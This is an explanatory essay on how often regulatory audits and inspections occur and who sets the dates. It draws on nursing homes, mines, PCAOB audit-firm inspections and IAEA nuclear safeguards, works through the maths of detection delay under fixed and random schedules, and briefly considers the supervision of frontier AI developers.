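# How Often Audits Should Occur: Fixed Schedules and Discretion in Regulatory Verification

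## What can an audit schedule look like, and who decides it?

An audit schedule is the rule or practice that determines when someone will next check an organisation's work. Governments set these schedules for nursing homes, medical-device factories, pharmacies and nuclear sites. Governments that are beginning to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to write them too. A schedule determines both how often checks happen and who may choose or change the date, but these can be decided separately. For example, a legislature can fix the frequency and let an official, a private auditor or the firm itself choose the date.

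A hypothetical chemical plant filters its waste water before releasing it into a river. One day a bypass valve sticks open, and some of the water flows into the river unfiltered. Production continues, no alarm sounds, and nobody downstream can tell. The fault lasts until someone inspects the plant, so the harm depends largely on when the next check happens.

### Kinds of check

An audit is a structured check of work against stated criteria, done by someone who is not responsible for that work, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary page *Audit* takes this separation of roles from the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An employee of the plant can therefore audit the filters, as long as she does not run them.

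An inspection is a visit or test by an official body, the inspectorate, to see whether the plant follows the rules. Standards bodies use the word more broadly. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the joint vocabulary of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines an inspection as an examination of an object to determine whether it conforms to requirements, whoever carries it out. An inventory check compares a physical count or measurement of a stock with the records, such as the drums of solvent in the store with the drums listed in the books.

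Certification is an independent body's statement that the plant has met stated requirements. The plant can change the day after, so certifiers repeat some of their checks to keep the certificate valid. ISO/IEC call this repetition surveillance. A surveillance audit is the shorter audit between certification and recertification.

Auditors also classify checks by who carries them out. A first-party check comes from the organisation itself, a second-party check from a customer or someone else with an interest as a user, and a third-party check from an independent body. Government does not fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC list regulators among their second-party examples, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

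These labels leave open who sets the audit date. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American, and divides an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. It found that public bodies were more heavily involved where information is sensitive, verification is costly, risks are uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. Setting the date is a fourth task, and it can fall to a party that does none of the other three.

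### Ways of timing a check, and the parties who choose

On a fixed schedule, the inspector comes at a set interval, such as every 12 months, or no later than a set time after the last visit, such as 12 months. On a risk-based schedule, the interval depends on a score for the plant's hazards and past compliance, so a plant with a clean record might be inspected every three years and one with a poor record every six months. Random inspections take place on dates chosen by chance, so the plant cannot foresee them. An event-triggered audit follows a spill, a complaint, a relocation or a new production line.

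The legislature, the regulator, the local inspectorate, the auditor or the audited party may decide when an audit occurs. How they use this discretion depends on their role. A regulator uses it to lengthen or shorten the interval for a whole class of plants, and a local inspector uses it to decide which plant to visit on a given day. An audited party uses it to choose the day of its own audit.

In American controlled-drug law, Congress, the federal regulator and individual states can all set the date of a stock count. The U.S. Code's *Records and reports of registrants* requires a full count on 1 May 1971, or when a business starts, and another every second year, with regulations to permit a shift of up to six months to match the firm's ordinary stocktaking. The eCFR's *Inventory requirements*, the federal rule as it stood in July 2026, lets a pharmacy or manufacturer count on any date within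 two years of its last biennial count. New Hampshire OPLC's *Board of Dental Examiners Inventory of Controlled Substances*, a notice to dentists, gives a fixed date under state law, 1 May of odd-numbered years, which matches a two-year cycle starting in 1971. The federal rule also requires every registered business that holds a substance to count it on the day it first becomes controlled.

The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), combines several kinds of audit timing in one annex. The auditor is a notified body, an organisation designated to assess products before they go on sale. As first adopted, the law requires it to audit most manufacturers at least once every 12 months. At least once every five years, it must also make an unannounced audit at random, following a plan it keeps from the manufacturer. The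 notified body decides whether a manufacturer's planned substantial changes call for an extra audit. The legislature therefore sets the minimum frequency, and the auditor chooses the dates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend this law to lighten its burdens, so these figures may change. The EU's AI Act gives the auditor more discretion. Its annex on conformity assessment, published by the European Commission as *Annex 7*, requires "periodic audits" without specifying an interval.

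Whether to give notice is a separate choice from how to set the date. A plant can anticipate an unannounced inspection if the inspector always comes in the first week of March, and if the inspector picks the date at random but writes two weeks before, the plant has two weeks to prepare.

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, judged predictability by date alone, classing an inspection as predictable if it fell within 15 days of the anniversary of the last one. By mid-2005, 14.5 per cent of inspections did. Federal law allowed at most 15 months between inspections of a home and required a statewide average of 12 months, but states chose the days. They treated the period from 9 to 15 months after the last visit as their window. Choosing dates at random from that window would put about one inspection in six within 15 days of the anniversary, so the national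 figure is weaker evidence of predictable scheduling than it seems. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between states. In one state, more than half of inspections fell within 15 days of the anniversary.

### How long a fault goes undetected

Suppose the valve sticks at a random moment and stays stuck until the next check, which always finds the fault. If checks come exactly every *T* months, the fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 months on average and *T* at most. That is an average of 6 months and a maximum of 12 for yearly checks, and 3 and 6 for half-yearly checks.

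Irregular checks take longer on average to find a fault than evenly spaced checks made at the same average rate. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) explains why with a bus timetable that has six gaps of 4 minutes and three gaps of 12 minutes in each hour. The average gap is 6 minutes 40 seconds. A passenger who arrives at a random moment waits 4 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 20 seconds if the gaps were equal. The wait is longer because the 12-minute gaps fill 36 of the 60 minutes, so the passenger is more likely to arrive during one of them. The same calculation applies to a valve that sticks at a random time between audits held months apart. In general, the average delay is the mean of the squared interval divided by twice the mean interval, which equals half the mean interval only when all the intervals are equal.

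Fully random checks are equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was; mathematicians call this a Poisson process. Masuda and Hiraoka (2020) point out in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* that the wait from any moment then follows the same distribution as a whole interval between checks. The average delay is therefore *T*, twice the figure for regular checks, and individual delays have no upper limit. The chance that a fault outlasts *t* months is e^(−*t*/*T*). With one random check a year on average, 37 per cent of faults last longer than a year and 14 per cent longer than two.

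| Schedule | Average delay (months) | Longest delay (months) | Faults that outlast 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months exactly | 6 | 12 | none |
| Every 6 months exactly | 3 | 6 | none |
| Random, every 12 months on average | 12 | no limit | 37% |
| Random, every 6 months on average | 6 | no limit | 14% |
| Each interval drawn evenly from 9 to 15 months | 6.1 | 15 | 6% |

Two random checks a year thus give the same average delay as one regular check a year. The last row applies the nursing-home window to the plant. Choosing each interval at random from that window barely increases the average delay and hides the exact date, but the plant's operators still know that they won't be checked for nine months after every visit.

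Bunched visits cause longer average delays than visits timed purely at random. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) describes how the average wait can exceed the average interval once the gaps vary enough. If the gaps between visits to a plant run 1, 1 and 34 months, and then repeat, the plant has one visit a year on average but an average delay of 16 months. A rule that limits only the average interval therefore guarantees little to any single site. The 15-month limit for each nursing home adds protection that the 12-month state average does not provide.

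All these figures assume that a check finds the fault. Suppose instead that the plant manager learns of the stuck valve and can force it shut on the day of a visit he expects, though this slows production. On the fixed schedule, the inspector finds nothing in months 12, 24 and 36, and the delay has no limit. A random visit without notice still finds the valve open, after *T* months on average, so random visits now rank above the fixed schedule.

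A fixed schedule loses its advantage in average delay over random visits well before the manager can hide the fault every time. If he hides it from each scheduled visit with probability *h*, independently each time, the average delay on the fixed schedule becomes *T*/2 + *Th*/(1 − *h*). The first term is the wait for the first visit, and the second adds *T* months for every visit that misses the fault. The total exceeds *T*, the average delay under random visits, once *h* exceeds one third. With yearly visits, a fault that the manager hides half the time goes undetected for 18 months on average, compared with 12 under random inspection.

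The threshold is rough. A manager who has fooled one inspector probably finds the next one easier to fool, which lowers the threshold, and a random visit may also miss things, which raises it. A manager who repairs the valve because a visit is coming has done what the inspectorate wanted. He may also keep count of the visits, as the inspected party does in the models of *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), and break the rules once the inspector has none left.

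### The case for fixed schedules and the case for discretion

One argument for fixed schedules is that they guarantee a minimum frequency of audits. A maximum interval limits how long a fault that an audit can detect goes unnoticed, even at a plant that nobody suspects. A fixed schedule can also give audits priority when agencies allocate their budgets. GAO reported that federal guidance to the states put regular nursing-home inspections in the highest of four priority tiers and complaint investigations in the second. The drawback is that complaint investigations rank lower even though a complaint may point to harm that is happening now.

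Another argument for fixed intervals is that they let a regulator compare results across plants, districts and years. The European Commission made a similar argument in its recommendation on medical device audits, published on EUR-Lex, which set benchmarks because notified bodies differed in how they interpreted the rules and how they behaved. But equal intervals do not ensure consistent inspections. American nursing homes all came under the same 15-month limit, yet inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 6 per cent of homes in one state and about 54 per cent in another, which GAO took as a sign of inconsistent inspection.

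Fixed schedules should also be harder to influence, because a firm gains nothing by lobbying an official who cannot postpone an audit. GAO mentioned anecdotal reports of pressure on inspectors to overlook or downgrade their findings. Those reports concerned findings rather than scheduling, but it is natural to infer that officials who can move an audit date would face similar pressure.

One argument for discretion is that it lets inspectors act on local knowledge. An inspector who hears that a plant has dismissed its maintenance crew can go next week instead of waiting for a visit scheduled for November. Discretion should also waste less time, since inspectors can spend fewer days at well-run plants and more at badly run ones. In the nursing-home system, states selected a few of the worst homes for two full inspections a year and also investigated complaints between regular visits.

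In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that public servants should supervise these companies, with standing powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Officials could then adjust their oversight as the technology changes, start with informal guidance, and oversee companies more lightly if they are open with them. Wills also warns that decisions could be arbitrary or biased, that firms could be unsure how to comply, and that officials could defer to an industry that can pay them far more than the state does. Wills draws on how supervision works in banking and other industries, but does not measure whether supervised firms are safer.

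Field data could contradict the case for discretion or the case for fixed schedules. If discretion works as its advocates expect, inspectors who choose their own targets should find more serious faults per visit than they would on a fixed schedule. If fixed schedules work, sites under them should have fewer very long gaps between visits, and powerful firms should go no longer between visits than other firms.

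Local knowledge is a fair reason to let an inspector pick the day of an audit, but a weaker reason to let the plant manager pick it. The manager knows more about the valve than any inspector does, but unlike the inspector, he has a motive to pick a day when nobody will find it open.

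## How do regulators arrive at an interval for inspections and audits?

Lawmakers who choose an inspection interval have little evidence to go on. In the 1980s a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, considered how often inspectors should visit nursing homes. Its report, *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (1986), acknowledged that there was no valid information on the best interval for catching violations before they became serious, even though some states had experimented with flexible schedules. The committee settled on an average of one inspection a year because consumer groups, regulators and nursing homes all considered that reasonable and necessary.

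Regulators can turn such a judgement into a schedule by fixing the interval in law, sorting firms into tiers by size, basing the interval on a measured hazard, or issuing a certificate that expires.

### Numbers written into law

The US Congress set a minimum number of yearly inspections for mines. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* requires federal inspectors to inspect all of every underground mine at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice, without advance notice. It gives no reason for either number. Congress may have required more inspections of underground mines because they seemed more dangerous, but that would not explain why it chose four instead of three or six. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which carries out the inspections, repeats both figures on its page *Mine Inspections*.

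A required number of visits per year does not limit the time between them. Inspectors could visit a surface mine twice in January and twice in December of the following year, making two visits in each calendar year but none for 22 months in between. Nothing suggests that inspectors work this way, but only a maximum interval between visits would rule it out.

Regulators can also read exceptions into a required number of inspections. According to an archived MSHA page, seasonal and intermittent mines receive fewer inspections, although the clause that sets the number makes no exception for them. In fiscal year 2000, the agency made about 20,000 regular inspections at 15,000 mines. Two inspections per mine would have totaled 30,000, and underground mines were due four each. Either the exception covered a large share of mines or inspectors missed some required inspections.

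Nursing-home rules limit the interval between inspections. eCFR's *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities* (1994), the federal regulation as it stood in August 2026, keeps the 15-month limit for each home, counted from the last day of its previous regular inspection, and the 12-month state average. Both figures match the Institute of Medicine committee's proposal. The committee wanted intervals to range from 9 to 15 months, depending on each home's record, so that homes could not predict the date. It insisted on the 12-month average so that this flexibility would not lead to fewer inspections. The regulation has no 9-month minimum, and it lets states decide which homes wait longest.

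The 15-month limit caps the wait for every home, which a 12-month average alone would not do. The average keeps states from making 15 months their normal interval. If the limit were the only rule, a state with 100 homes could inspect each one every 15 months and carry out 80 inspections a year instead of 100. Under both rules, a home can wait 15 months only if other homes wait less than 12.

Because of how officials calculate the average, a state that concentrates on its worst homes must do more inspections overall to comply. At the end of each fiscal year, officials average the latest interval for every home. Suppose a state has 100 homes and wants to inspect the worst every 6 months and the others every 15. To keep the average at 12 months, it must put a third of its homes on the six-month schedule, which takes 120 inspections a year. Inspecting every home yearly takes 100. With only 100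 inspections, the state could visit one home in six every 6 months and the rest every 15, but the average interval would then be 13.5 months, which breaks the rule.

Averaging inspections instead of intervals would avoid this problem. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees these inspections, does this for rural health clinics. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mission & Priorities Document*, the number of inspections a state does each year should be at least 16.7 per cent of its number of clinics, an average of one inspection per clinic every six years. Separately, no clinic should go more than seven years without an inspection. A state with 60 clinics should therefore do 10 inspections a year, but it needs fewer than 9 to keep every clinic within the seven-year limit. It can use the rest for the clinics it is most concerned about.

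CMS also adds 0.9 of a month to every limit expressed in months, so that inspectors can finish a visit already under way. It therefore tracks the 15-month limit for nursing homes as 15.9 months and the 12-month average as 12.9. A state that averaged 12.9 months would make about 93 inspections a year for every 100 homes.

States may inspect a nursing home more often than the minimum whenever they need to check compliance. The regulation also allows but does not require them to inspect within 60 days of a change of owner, management firm, administrator or director of nursing. The Institute of Medicine committee had wanted these inspections to be standard practice, because even an excellent home can deteriorate quickly when key staff leave. States have less choice over the few worst homes that receive two full inspections a year, because CMS now requires one at least every 186 days.

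### Tiers by size

Congress based inspection intervals for accounting firms on how many clients they have. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed or selling securities in the United States. *15 USC 7214* requires it to inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 such companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. A firm with 101 clients must therefore be inspected three times as often as a firm with 99. The number of clients is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it is a rough measure of what investors could lose, because a firm with a few very large clients falls into the three-year tier.

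The PCAOB's own rules, in *Section 4. Inspections*, express these intervals in calendar years. A large firm is due an inspection in each calendar year and a smaller one at least once in every three. Counting this way allows longer gaps, since inspections in January of one year and December of the next satisfy the annual rule despite being almost two years apart. If the smaller firms' rule applies to any three consecutive calendar years, their inspections can be almost four years apart.

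Congress let the PCAOB change both intervals by rule if it finds that a different schedule is consistent with the purposes of the law, the public interest and the protection of investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also approve the change, according to an official notice reproduced by Justia (2010). The PCAOB therefore has more freedom than the mine inspectorate, but it must use that freedom openly and for a whole class of firms, so an individual inspector cannot postpone a visit to a favoured firm.

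The Board has used this power to manage its own workload. Hundreds of small firms registered in 2003 and 2004, when the inspection system was new. If each had kept to a three-year schedule, the Board would have faced a surge of inspections every third year from then on, according to PCAOB's *Retention of Rule 4003(d) Relating to Inspection Frequency*. It therefore allowed itself more time for the first two inspections of these firms so that it could spread them out. This did not affect the annual inspections of large firms. The Board also postponed first inspections of some foreign firms from 2009 to as late as 2012, on condition that it inspected some of them each year and announced how it would choose the order.

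A larger change affected firms that play a substantial role in an audit without signing the final report. In early 2010, the notice reproduced by Justia still described a rule requiring the PCAOB to inspect these firms every three years. The current rule requires it to inspect at least 5 per cent of them each year. At that rate, if inspections were spread evenly, each firm would be inspected about once every 20 years. The statutory minimum does not prevent such a long interval, because it applies only to firms that regularly provide audit reports.

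Unusually, the PCAOB began inspecting auditors of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, before it settled how often inspections should happen. It set up an interim programme partly to learn whether to treat some classes differently or exempt some auditors, and what minimum frequency to set. PCAOB's *All About Updates* (2026) lists a proposal for a permanent programme on the agenda for 19 November 2026. A regulator that begins this way can base its interval on what inspectors found, but it has no minimum frequency to rely on in the meantime.

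Even a strict interval guarantees only that inspections take place, not that they are rigorous. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, argued that there was reason to suspect pressure on the inspection programme to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. This is one critic's suspicion, but if it is right, the largest firms could be inspected every year, as the rule requires, and still be treated leniently.

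### Intervals that follow a measured risk

Mine law also contains a simple risk-based schedule that depends mainly on methane, an explosive gas that escapes from coal and rock. When a mine releases a lot of methane, Congress requires spot inspections of all or part of the mine at irregular intervals, in addition to the full inspections.

| Methane released in 24 hours (cubic feet) | At least one spot inspection every | Visits in a year of 250 working days |
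|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000,000 | 5 working days | 50 |
| More than 500,000, up to 1,000,000 | 10 working days | 25 |
| More than 200,000, up to 500,000 | 15 working days | about 17 |
| 200,000 or less | none required for methane | 0 |

An underground mine that releases 620,000 cubic feet of methane in 24 hours falls into the second band, so inspectors must make a spot inspection at least every 10 working days, or about 25 a year. The four full inspections bring the total to about 29 visits. If the miners open a new seam and the reading rises to 1.1 million, the interval drops to 5 working days and the total rises to about 54. If the reading falls to 480,000, the interval lengthens to 15 working days and the total drops to about 21.

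If a gas ignition or explosion has killed or seriously injured someone at the mine in the previous five years, the interval is 5 working days, even if the mine now releases little methane. The same interval applies if officials find another especially hazardous condition. Officials decide whether a condition is especially hazardous, but once they decide that it is, the law sets the minimum number of visits.

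This schedule is easy to check, since anyone with the reading can work out the interval. But like other schedules based on bands, it treats similar cases differently near a cutoff. A mine that releases 510,000 cubic feet receives about eight more spot inspections a year than one that releases 490,000, although their risks are nearly the same. Apart from serious gas accidents, the operator's record of following the rules does not affect the interval. Congress dealt with that separately by telling officials to write guidelines for additional inspections, based on hazards and on their experience under the law.

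Risk-based schedules for health care draw on more inputs. Each year, CMS gives the states a list of kidney dialysis centres with poor outcomes, and the states are expected to inspect every centre on it. A centre that stays on the list for a second year can escape a second inspection if it meets five conditions. To see how they work, take a centre that appeared on the lists for both 2025 and 2026:

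1. It is on both lists, so it meets the first condition.
2. The state inspected it in the last fiscal year because of its 2025 result.
3. Inspectors found no problems, or only lesser ones for which they accepted a plan of correction.
4. Nobody has since made a complaint that the state placed in either of the two most urgent classes.
5. Officials know of no other concern about its quality of care, after checking with the regional dialysis network.

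The state may then defer the inspection. If inspectors had found a more serious problem, or if a patient had since made an urgent complaint, the centre would be due another inspection this year. A centre that never appears on the list falls under a general limit of three and a half years. The deferral rule lets a recent inspection outweigh a poor statistical ranking, which is sensible if the centre ranks poorly because its patients are unusually sick, but risky if the inspectors missed something.

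Whether a state keeps to such an interval depends on where the work ranks in its budget. CMS still uses four tiers of priority, with regular nursing-home inspections at the top, and expects states to plan for the higher tiers first. Hospitals without private accreditation have three inspection targets, listed from highest priority to lowest: no more than five years between inspections, no more than four, and an average of three. A state without enough money to meet all three may meet only the five-year limit. States must tell CMS in their budget plans which work they expect to leave undone.

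Money also explains why CMS has begun to vary the depth of nursing-home inspections. Congress has held the annual inspection budget flat since 2015, according to CMS (2026). In July 2026 the agency announced that, from September, homes with strong records would have a shorter inspection with fewer staff. About 12 per cent of homes were to qualify at first. A home needs a five-star overall rating, accurate data, no recent change of ownership, and no findings of harm or substandard care in the last inspection cycle. The state can still carry out a full inspection if it has concerns, for example after a complaint.

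The 15-month limit still applies to every home, but those with good records now get a lighter visit. This partly addresses the Institute of Medicine committee's complaint, forty years earlier, that inspectors examined every home with the same intensity, whatever its record, and often lacked the staff to follow up at the worst ones. A lighter visit requires less of the home and the state than a full one, and still puts inspectors on site, where they may notice that a good home has started to decline. However, it may miss problems that a full visit would have found.

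Financial regulators may be moving in a similar direction. In August 2026, PCAOB (2026) published discussion materials on an inspection approach informed by a firm's quality control, the internal system it uses to keep its audits up to standard. For now, PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures* restates the existing annual and three-yearly intervals.

### Certificates that expire

A regulator can also tie audits to a certificate that expires. The certificate allows the audited party to operate, or to make some claim about its work, until a set date, and the party must pass another audit to continue. In principle, this gives it a reason to press for an audit before the certificate runs out, whereas a mine operator loses nothing when an inspector fails to arrive.

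American nursing homes worked under this system in the 1980s. Their certification lasted exactly 12 months, and the state had to inspect them at least 90 days before it expired. Operators could therefore often use the expiry date to predict the visit to within several weeks. Some states inspected in the same week every year. In others, auditors or the fire marshal visited a set number of weeks before the inspectors.

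The threat of expiry also turned out to be weak, because courts required the same hearing before the government could remove a home from the programme, whether or not its agreement had expired. The Institute of Medicine committee recommended abolishing the fixed term, as a group of nursing homes, consumers and regulators had done in 1983. The interval now runs from the end of the last inspection, so a late visit no longer leaves a home without a valid agreement.

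This history shows that a certification scheme needs a rule for what happens the day after a certificate expires, and an authority willing to apply it. Nursing homes were a hard case, because officials who closed one had to find new homes for its residents, so expiring certificates won't necessarily fail everywhere. An expiry date has more force if customers refuse to buy from an uncertified firm, or if the law prohibits sales without a certificate.

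CMS lets approved private accrediting organisations vouch for certain providers, including many hospitals and dialysis centres. The accreditor then carries out routine inspections under its own procedures, and the state's routine schedule no longer applies. State inspectors can still inspect a provider after a serious complaint.

### When a check is late

Under most of these laws, a late inspection has no consequences for the audited party. When a state falls behind on nursing-home inspections, the regulation allows CMS to train the state's inspectors, demand a plan of correction, take over their scheduling or, for homes in the federal Medicare programme, begin to end its agreement with the state. These measures give a state reason to keep to the schedule, but they do little for residents of a home whose inspection is already overdue. The main inspection provisions for mines and audit firms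 contain no penalty for an inspectorate that falls behind.

Emergencies can also suspend the schedule. If a disaster or a lapse in federal funding prevents a state from working normally, CMS can approve a reduced programme whose priorities include serious complaints and immediate threats to life, but not routine inspections.

| Regime | Interval | Who may lengthen it | Consequence of a missed check |
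|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mines | Four full inspections a year | Congress | None in the inspection provision |
| Surface mines | Two full inspections a year | Congress; MSHA inspects seasonal mines less often | None in the inspection provision |
| Mines that release much methane | A spot inspection every 5, 10 or 15 working days | Congress; the interval also lengthens if the reading falls into a lower band | None in the inspection provision |
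| Nursing homes | At most 15 months, with a state average of at most 12 | Federal authorities; states cannot | CMS can take corrective action against the state |
| Nursing homes in the 1980s | Yearly, before a 12-month certificate expired | Federal authorities | The agreement expired, but removing the home still required a hearing |
| Dialysis centres without private accreditation | Within the year if on the poor-outcomes list; otherwise at most 3.5 years | CMS, in its yearly priorities; states may defer some repeat visits | The state reports the unfinished work to CMS |
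| Audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients | Every calendar year | PCAOB, by rule and with SEC approval | None in the frequency rule |
| Audit firms with 1 to 100 public-company clients | Once in three calendar years | PCAOB, by rule and with SEC approval | None in the frequency rule |
| Firms that only assist in such audits | At least 5 per cent of them each year | PCAOB, by rule and with SEC approval | None in the frequency rule |

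## How often are stocks of nuclear material and pathogens counted, and who chooses?

Nuclear inspectors have a firmer basis than most regulators for deciding how often to inspect, because they can estimate how long it would take to turn a stolen stock into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, used such estimates to set its inspection schedule. American rules on dangerous pathogens require a laboratory to audit a whole collection after certain events, but not at regular intervals.

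### From bomb-making time to inspection interval

The IAEA starts with the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The 2022 edition of its glossary puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up at least 20 per cent of it. For less enriched uranium, which would need more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

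The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the device. The estimate excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives the timeliness goals that go with these estimates. A timeliness goal is the target maximum time between a diversion and its detection, and the agency uses it to decide how often to inspect. The table's last column shows how many evenly spaced visits a year each goal implies.

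| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 |

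The agency allows three months for irradiated fuel, which has spent time in a reactor, because a state would first have to separate the plutonium or uranium from highly radioactive waste.

The goal for a store with 10 kg of plutonium oxide, slightly more than a significant quantity, is one month, so inspectors should visit about every month. But a state that emptied the store the day after a visit could convert the oxide into metal parts in one to three weeks, before the inspectors returned. The mismatch is larger for material already in metal form, which inspectors would have to check every week instead of every month to be sure of returning before the quickest conversion was complete. The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium match only the slowest estimates of conversion time.

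The IAEA therefore calculated its intervals but rounded them in favour of fewer visits. It claimed only that detection times should correspond approximately to conversion times. It also relies on deterrence, since a real risk of early detection may hold a state back even if timely detection is not certain.

The agency has not always met these timeliness goals. In 2000 it fully met them at 85 per cent of facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and partly met them at another 7 per cent, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD 2017).

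### Iraq's plan for the time between inspections

Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of the country's safeguarded highly enriched uranium after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990, as the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports. The uranium was research-reactor fuel that the agency's inspectors knew about and checked. Iraq had launched a crash programme to turn it into a weapon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

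That timing would have given Iraq the most time possible before the next routine visit. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), citing the IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997), says that Iraq was ready to begin recovering uranium from the fuel of one of its reactors by January 1991. The Gulf War then interrupted the work. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimated that without the war, the crash programme would have produced one or two weapons, but no sooner than 1991.

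Iraq's fuel also shows a weakness in basing goals on a significant quantity. The fresh fuel contained less than 15 kg of uranium, well short of 25 kg of uranium-235. FAS puts the uranium-235 in the irradiated fuel at about 36 kg, which exceeds a significant quantity, but irradiated fuel has a three-month goal. A state that planned to use both could start with the fresh fuel, which is quicker to process, while it extracted the uranium from the irradiated fuel. A schedule that treats the two stocks separately could underestimate how soon the state would have enough for a bomb.

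The war stopped the programme, so nobody can know whether the next inspection would have come soon enough. Routine inspections had not revealed the plan, which emerged after the war, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. Even then, inspectors feared that Iraq had removed and hidden the fuel, the IAEA wrote in its *Bulletin* in 1992. The last of the highly enriched uranium left Iraq by air in February 1994, according to Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats in *Nuclear inspections in Iraq*.

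### Fewer scheduled visits, and some random ones

Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material and sites that states declared. The discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states led it to adopt a model additional protocol in 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. If a state has such a protocol in force and inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden nuclear work, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then apply integrated safeguards, which allow lighter checks at some facilities. By the end of 2021, 69 states without nuclear weapons were under integrated safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

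These lighter checks follow from how the agency estimates conversion time. Its standard estimate assumes that the state has a secret conversion plant ready to run. Without such a plant, the state would need longer to make a weapon, so inspectors can visit less often if they are confident that none exists. The 2001 glossary therefore allowed longer timeliness goals for such states. This reasoning is sound only if the agency is right that there are no hidden plants, and it had missed much of Iraq's weapons programme before 1991.

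Short-notice random inspections can replace some scheduled visits. Suppose inspectors used to visit a reactor's spent-fuel pool every three months. With a one-year goal, they might make one scheduled and one random visit a year, half as many as before. After the scheduled visit, the operator still could not be sure of having months before the next one. Short notice also leaves less time for concealment. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another facility for an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies. Both are easier to arrange when the operator knows the inspection date.

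Integrated safeguards also gave the IAEA more discretion. Its older Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, set how often to inspect each type of facility and assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material. The agency now writes an approach for each state, with a risk-based schedule for the whole country. It bases the approach on six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's ability to use measures such as random inspections there.

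States have some influence over this schedule, because the IAEA consults them and considers how well they cooperate. For example, a state that permits remote transmission of monitoring data gives the agency another way to check the state's facilities. The agency's approach to each state and its yearly inspection plan are internal documents, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it treats similar states alike. Under the older criteria, anyone who knew a facility's type and the material in it could predict roughly how often inspectors should come.

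### What a stocktake can miss

Frequent visits are best at catching an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity all at once. Inspectors may not notice if someone takes a few grams a week. To detect this, they need a material balance, which compares what should be in the plant with what a physical inventory finds there. The IAEA calls any difference "material unaccounted for", and American regulators call it the "inventory difference".

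Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium and counts its stock every six months.

| Entry | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured stock on 1 January | 400.0 |
| Received by 30 June | + 300.0 |
| Shipped by 30 June | − 280.0 |
| Stock that should remain | 420.0 |
| Stock measured on 30 June | 419.2 |
| Inventory difference | 0.8 |

The missing 0.8 kg might have been stolen or be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales might simply be wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has a rule for separating large gaps from ordinary error, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*. The factory must investigate if the difference exceeds both 300 grams of uranium-235 and three times its standard error, a measure of how much the result typically varies because of imprecise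 measurement. If the standard error is 0.3 kg, the threshold is 0.9 kg and the factory need not investigate. If better scales cut the standard error to 0.2 kg, the threshold would fall to 0.6 kg and the same gap would require an investigation.

A high threshold limits false alarms, but more small thefts go undetected. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.3 kg, a theft of 0.9 kg has a 50 per cent chance of triggering an investigation, and a theft of about 1.3 kg has a 90 per cent chance. The IAEA's statistical tests involve the same compromise. In 2001 it used a detection probability of 90 per cent where it wanted a high level and 20 per cent where a low level was enough, and it usually kept false alarms to 5 per cent or less.

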